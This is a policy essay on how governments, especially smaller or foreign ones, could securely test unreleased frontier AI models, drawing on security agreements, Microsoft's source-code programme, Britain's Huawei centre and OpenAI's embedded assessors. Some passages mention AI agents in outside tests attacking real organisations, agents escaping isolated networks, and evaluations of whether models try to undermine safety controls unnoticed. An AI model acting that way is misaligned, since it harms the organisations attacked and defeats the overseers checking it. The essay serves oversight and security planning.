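The testers would need clearances. Before granting one, a government checks a person's criminal record, finances and foreign connections, and it checks more thoroughly if the person will handle the most sensitive material. An AI company can call a former employer but can't search an intelligence agency's files, so it has to rely on the testers' own government. That is a problem if the company is worried about that government.

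Cleared testers would work at an accredited site, which is a building and computer network that inspectors have approved for a given level of secrets. Inspectors check the locks, the network connections and the people who repair the machines. They would also have to check contractors, because outsiders got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

A security agreement between governments and a contract with the developer would set out each party's obligations. In a security agreement, one government promises to protect another's secrets to an agreed standard. The contract would cover the model, including which version the testers get, how long they have it, which tests they may run and who may read the results. Without a contract, a company whose secrets leaked would have to ask its own government to complain on its behalf.

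The contract would also need rules for reporting problems and ending access. Testers might have to report a break-in within a set number of hours, and the developer could cancel their logins at once. The government would want some protection too, because a developer that could stop a test for any reason and keep all the records could get rid of testers who had found something embarrassing.

A government that wants access for defensive use needs most of the same arrangements, plus limits on what the developer may log and whom it may tell. India's cyber agency, CERT-In, has kept its Mythos experiments small to avoid exposing government data.

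### The US-India agreements of 2002 and 2019

In January 2002 the United States and India signed a General Security of Military Information Agreement, in which each promised to protect the other's classified military information. The United States has similar agreements with dozens of countries. They normally require the recipient to protect information about as well as the country that supplied it would, to use it only for the agreed purpose, and to get the supplier's consent before passing it to a third country. Each government vets its own people and vouches for them, so the United States doesn't have to investigate Indian personnel itself.

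For 17 years the agreement allowed the United States to share classified information with the Indian government and state-owned arms makers, but not with private Indian companies. The two countries extended it to private companies in December 2019 with an Industrial Security Annex. In autumn 2021 their officials were still meeting in Delhi to work out the procedures, and agreed in principle to set up a joint working group. A government that started negotiating a similar agreement for AI now could easily miss several generations of models before the agreement was working.

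The existing agreements almost certainly don't cover a model such as Mythos, which is the unclassified product of a private company. The US government can't simply classify the model, because the executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A model that a company trained with its own money doesn't fit that description, although one built under a defence contract might.

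Test results may be easier to share than the model itself. If the National Security Agency wrote a classified report on how well a model could attack power stations, the report would be government information, and the 2002 agreement might let the US government share it with India's military. But India still wouldn't get the model, and its officials couldn't show the report to a private power company whose staff had no clearances. The developer's engineers would also need clearances to read the report.

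The two governments could instead negotiate another annex for unclassified commercial technology, using the existing security officers and inspection procedures and adding protection for trade secrets. Since May 2025, Japan's domestic law has included a clearance system for sensitive economic information, which covers employees of private companies as well as officials. That system protects information the Japanese government has designated, so it would also need to be adapted before it could protect an American company's model.

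However, no annex would oblige anyone to share a model. The 2002 agreement sets out how India must protect what it receives, but doesn't entitle it to anything. India had been a party for 24 years when the Commerce Department cut off access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, yet the order treated Indian officials like any other foreigners.

### Microsoft's source code programme

Some companies have shown their secrets to foreign governments without a treaty. Microsoft started its Government Security Program in January 2003, when many governments suspected that Windows might contain backdoors for American spies. The program lets approved agencies read the source code of Windows and other products so they can check for backdoors themselves.

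Microsoft says that more than 45 countries and international organisations, represented by over 90 agencies, have joined the programme, but it has publicly named only some of them. Russia and NATO were among the first members, and China joined within weeks. Microsoft later opened "transparency centers" for inspecting code in the United States, Belgium, Singapore, Brazil and China. Membership therefore did not depend on wealth or on an alliance with the United States.

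Participation is free, but members must sign an agreement with Microsoft. Named officials can read the code online with secure credentials or visit a centre, where they work on Microsoft's equipment and can't take the code away. Members can also get technical documents and information about threats.

The programme's security record looks good from outside. When parts of the source code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT leaked online in February 2004, Microsoft said the leak had nothing to do with the programme. That was the company's own conclusion, and an intelligence service that learned something useful from the code would not have disclosed it. Still, Microsoft has run the programme for more than two decades, which it would hardly have done if members had been leaking its code.

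Letting governments inspect its products helped Microsoft's sales, since a ministry that suspected a back door might have bought something else. An AI developer has a similar interest in reassuring foreign customers, but it can usually do so after launch. Members of Microsoft's programme mostly wanted to inspect products they already used, so it is a better precedent for deep access than for early access.

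### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain went further with Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied much of its telecom equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine its products for weaknesses. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the staff were British and held Developed Vetting, one of the country's highest clearances.

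In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board, chaired by a senior official from the intelligence agency GCHQ and later by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its members came from the government, the telecom companies and Huawei. Each year, auditors checked whether the centre was independent enough of Huawei, its owner, and the board published a report.

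Those reports grew steadily more critical of Huawei. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control. In 2019 it reported serious faults in how Huawei wrote and maintained its software, and little progress on the problems it had raised the year before. Huawei had promised an expensive reform programme, but the board had seen nothing to make it confident that the programme would work. The NCSC attributed the faults to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had planted them.

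The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code but couldn't reliably rebuild the finished software from it, so they couldn't be sure that the code they had examined was the code running in British networks. AI testers face the same difficulty when a developer changes a model between the test and the launch.

Huawei paid the salaries of staff at its UK evaluation centre and still received damning public reports, which suggests that evaluators can stay independent of a company that funds them. Security clearances helped, as did the oversight board, which could make the results public without Huawei's control. The centre was less successful at getting Huawei to fix the underlying problems.

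It also couldn't protect the arrangement from another government's decision. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer vouch for Huawei products built with substitute parts, and in July the British government ordered telecom companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

### What does not carry over to AI models

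A reading room like Microsoft's would be of little use for testing AI models unless it also had powerful computers. A programmer can follow what each part of Windows does by reading its source code, but testers can learn very little from reading a model's weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers. To learn whether a model will help with a cyberattack, they have to run it, often thousands of times.

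Theft of a model's weights is also more serious than theft of Windows source code. A thief with part of the Windows code would have needed years to turn it into a rival product, and anyone could already buy the finished one. Stolen weights could be used at once by anyone with enough AI chips, and the developer could not take them back with a later update. A state that wanted the model for cyberattacks would probably have the chips.

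Huawei's centre also differs in that it protected Britain from a company's product, whereas an AI test site has to protect the product from the people examining it. The site may also have to protect bystanders from the model. In 2026, agents in outside tests attacked real organisations. Locks and clearances wouldn't have stopped these attacks, which OpenAI attributed to test configurations and controls combined with the growing abilities of recent models.

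### RUSI's recommended controls

Hurel and colleagues, whose taskforce for the think tank RUSI rated the risks of outside testing, also recommend ways to reduce them. Many of their measures are ordinary computer security, such as having testers log in with hardware keys, making their credentials expire automatically, and working through a checklist when the test ends so that no account stays open.

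Other measures are specific to AI. The developer can watermark a model's outputs to help trace copied text, and can provide a "no-export environment", from which testers can't remove files. It can also review query patterns for signs of distillation. The contract can forbid testers to record outputs in a form suited to training another model, and require them to report a dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours.

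The taskforce recommends screening testers and varying their access according to their clearance or the purpose of the test. It also wants evaluators to pass a security assessment before they receive anything. An institute in a small country could use such an assessment to answer doubts about its competence if developers agreed on what it must cover. But the taskforce found no shared international standard, so an institute that satisfied Google might have to be assessed again for Anthropic.

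Developers are responsible for all the technical controls on the taskforce's list and share nearly all the other duties with the evaluators. A government would therefore have to screen its staff, protect its transcripts and destroy data on time, but it wouldn't have to invent watermarks or secure processors. Its duties cost less than the technical controls but depend on good habits.

Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access, but their list has no separate set of controls for it. The closest control is "sandboxed fine-tuning", which means retraining the model in an isolated environment. A cautious developer would probably also insist on using a separate copy of the model and deleting it afterwards.

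### Four ways to protect a model during a test

These controls can work in several technical settings, which differ mainly in where the weights are and who runs the computers.

| Arrangement | What the tester can measure | What can still leak | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored API access | Abilities and safeguards, judged from outputs | Outputs, jailbreaks, logins and the tester's own questions | Specialist staff | In regular use |
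| Testing at the developer's site | Also internal signals, training records and staff explanations, if the contract allows | Whatever testers remember, and their reports | Travel and months of staff time | Pilots with private evaluators |
| Secure remote facility | The same as an API, or more if the developer opens up internal signals | Notes, memories and approved results | Building, guarding and staffing the site | The parts exist, but no foreign government is known to test unreleased models this way |
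| Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use | Whatever the developer's approved software allows | Outputs, and possibly the weights if someone defeats the hardware | AI servers and specialist engineering | Suitable chips are on sale, but their protection is unproven against a hostile state |

Monitored API access can support serious work. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API that gave it access to the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails (METR, 2026). METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before publishing its post.

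An API test is also fairly cheap. At the prices UK AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, a hundred long simulated attacks would cost about $8,500. A newer model might cost several times as much, but salaries would still take up most of an institute's budget.

Testing at the developer's site suits questions that can't be answered from a model's outputs, such as whether training rewarded the model for cheating. The weights stay where they are, and the developer supplies the computers and decides what can leave the building. However, on-site testing takes a lot of the tester's staff time. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and an institute with a dozen researchers could hardly do that for several companies.

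Foreign testers would still be subject to American export controls if they travelled to the United States. Another order like the one in June could cut off a visiting official's access even at the developer's office.

A secure remote facility would save testers the journey. Officials would enter a guarded room in their own country, or in an ally's, and use terminals that displayed the model's answers but couldn't save or send them. National statistics offices already let researchers study confidential tax and census records this way, and staff check the results before releasing them. Checking would be harder for AI tests, because staff would need to know whether a page of code was a harmless example or a working weapon.

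A secure test room protects logins and transcripts well but adds little protection for the weights, which an API already keeps out of testers' reach. A developer might reasonably require one before providing a version with fewer safeguards, but requiring one for a week of ordinary queries would be excessive.

In the most ambitious arrangement, the developer would send encrypted model weights to a machine in the tester's country. The machine's processor produces a signed report of the software it is running, a check called attestation. If the report matches what the developer approved, the developer releases a key, and the processor decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. When the contract ends, the developer stops releasing keys.

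This arrangement, known as confidential computing, would let testers keep their questions from the developer. It could help even more with defensive use, because a cyber agency could examine its country's power grid software without sending it to a foreign company. Attestation could also show testers that they had the exact model customers would get, which the Huawei centre could never establish for Huawei's software.

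Nvidia has built the feature into its main AI chips since the H100, launched in 2022. But in October 2025 a group of American academics published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. With those keys, an attacker could also get around the check on Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and a government that hosts the machine has unrestricted physical access to it.

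British officials evidently thought the technology needed more work. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (January 2026) asked companies and researchers how to protect models on large computer systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, UK AISI and the NCSC run the programme behind it. They listed eight research areas, including copy protection for weights, better confidential computing, and ways to spot someone moving data between AI chips. They wanted confidential computing to resist side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use that can reveal what a chip is doing.

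The call asked respondents to classify each idea as a concept, a prototype or deployable today, and to estimate its cost and its effect on performance. It offered no funding or purchases, but the replies were to help shape technical pilots. A country hoping to host encrypted weights soon has reason to be cautious, because Britain has one of the strongest testing institutes and was still asking which methods worked.

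### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI provides the best recent evidence that outsiders can get deep access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI named the first four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

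The assessors can get much more access than an ordinary API test provides. Depending on the task, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and talk to the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safety controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
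| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

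Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement much like a security clearance. OpenAI approves each team member and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. The team works on OpenAI's premises, using devices the company provides. They get access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can ask for more. OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

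OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The complete report still goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. A government might accept a similar compromise, with the full report going to its ministers and a shorter one to the public.

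Apollo's terms with OpenAI address the risk that people will reveal secrets in conversation, which encryption can't prevent. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect secrets, but not just because a finding is unflattering. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes the announcements that contain these terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, a right it considers essential.

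Many safety researchers think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to meet staff not on the approved list, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

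The critics are right that these terms fall short of "employee-like" access. But the limits are partly encouraging for foreign governments, because they show that a developer can share unreleased models and still control who enters, what they see and what they take away. Few developers would extend access to a new institute abroad if it always meant letting outsiders move freely around the building.

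The agreements are weaker evidence about security. In early December they were three weeks old and Transluce's team had only just begun, so it is too early to tell whether the agreements prevent leaks. OpenAI also picked the assessors and had worked with some of them before. All four are private, and a developer may worry more about a visiting government official, who could also be working for an intelligence service.

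OpenAI gave UK AISI modified models and unreleased safeguards in 2025, before it had embedded assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper published in September 2026 by Charnock and seven co-authors, argues that working inside a company gives assessors deeper access under stronger security controls. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI's embedded assessment pilots last weeks or months, and no government has announced that it is taking part in one.

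### How a new government could work up to deeper tests

Suppose a middle-income country has just set up a testing institute with ten researchers and two security staff. The periods below are invented, but the order of the stages follows from how much harm a mistake would do at each one.

The institute could spend its first six months on open models, which it can download without anyone's permission. The researchers would build tests in the national languages and practise running AI agents on an isolated network. The security staff would vet the team, write rules for transcripts and try to break into their own systems. If an agent escaped or a laptop disappeared, the institute could fix the problem before holding anything secret.

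A developer could then give three named researchers monitored access to a model already on sale. They would log in with hardware keys, their accounts would expire after two weeks, and the model would have no internet tools. The developer would look for odd query patterns and check whether the institute reported its findings on time. A leak would do little damage because any customer could ask the same model the same questions.

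Next, the institute could test an unreleased model with its normal safeguards on. A leak might reveal the launch date and some of the model's abilities, but it would not give anyone a version that would help with a crime. The institute would learn whether its language tests found faults that American and British testers had missed. If they did, the developer would have a reason to continue; otherwise, the institute might do better to specialise in something else.

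Testing a version with fewer safeguards would require stricter security measures. Inspectors from outside the institute would check its site, the government would sign a security agreement with the United States, and the contract would set deadlines for reporting dangerous discoveries. Testers would work in a locked room and leave their phones outside. They might begin by asking the model questions about chemistry or computer code, and test agents with tools only after staff there had shown that they could monitor and stop the agents.

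For the deepest tests, two of the researchers could join an experienced team at the developer's site, where they would see internal signals and training records without their government holding a copy of the model. An institute that wanted to host encrypted weights would have to wait for better hardware, even if it had a good record.

The whole process might take two or three years, which is slow compared with the pace of AI, but the habits and agreements would still be useful for later models. A more serious problem is that the developer could keep changing the requirements. The contract should therefore set out what the institute has to do to reach each stage and how quickly the developer must decide. A security lapse could send the institute back a stage without ending the relationship.

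A ministry that wants a model for cyber defence wouldn't need to take the same route. It could first use the model on old software whose flaws are already public, then on live systems once it trusts the developer to handle its data. Doing this successfully would show that the ministry can protect a login and a list of flaws, but would be little evidence that it can test safeguards.

### Objections

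Some governments will find vetting, guards and AI specialists too expensive, and a poor country might prefer to spend the money on installing updates. Several countries could share a site, and a developer could pay for computing power, as OpenAI does for Transluce. But the countries sharing a site would have to agree on whose officials vet the staff, and they could all lose access if one of them was careless. For a country with very few specialists, joining another institute's tests may be the only affordable option.

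Other governments will dislike the loss of control. A ministry may not want Americans inspecting its buildings or an American company deciding which of its officials are acceptable. Defence agreements reduce this problem by letting each government vet its own people and by applying to both sides. Even Russia and China accepted the conditions of Microsoft's programme, which suggests that governments protective of their independence will do the same for a product they want to see badly enough. But an AI agreement would be more one-sided than a defence agreement, because most countries have no frontier models to offer for inspection in return.

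A closer relationship could also make testers less independent. An institute that hopes for deeper access has a reason to be lenient with the developer, and confidentiality rules could hide that leniency. The Huawei centre suggests that cleared staff can still criticise the company that pays for their work, provided that somebody else oversees them and publishes the results. Governments could ask for the same right as Apollo to explain publicly what they couldn't examine. Unlike private evaluators, they also need permission to warn hospitals or power companies about an urgent danger without waiting for approval from the developer's lawyers.

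The hardest objection to answer is that the home government can veto sharing. Britain has had a general security agreement with the United States since 1961, but the Commerce Department's June order still cut off UK AISI. A new agreement could require the US government to give reasons and notice, or let testers finish work they had already started, but it couldn't force an administration to keep sharing technology it had decided to withhold.

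Better security may not address the US government's concern. In September, officials described a policy of securing American systems first, under which a foreign institute would still have to wait even if its site were perfectly secure and its staff fully vetted.
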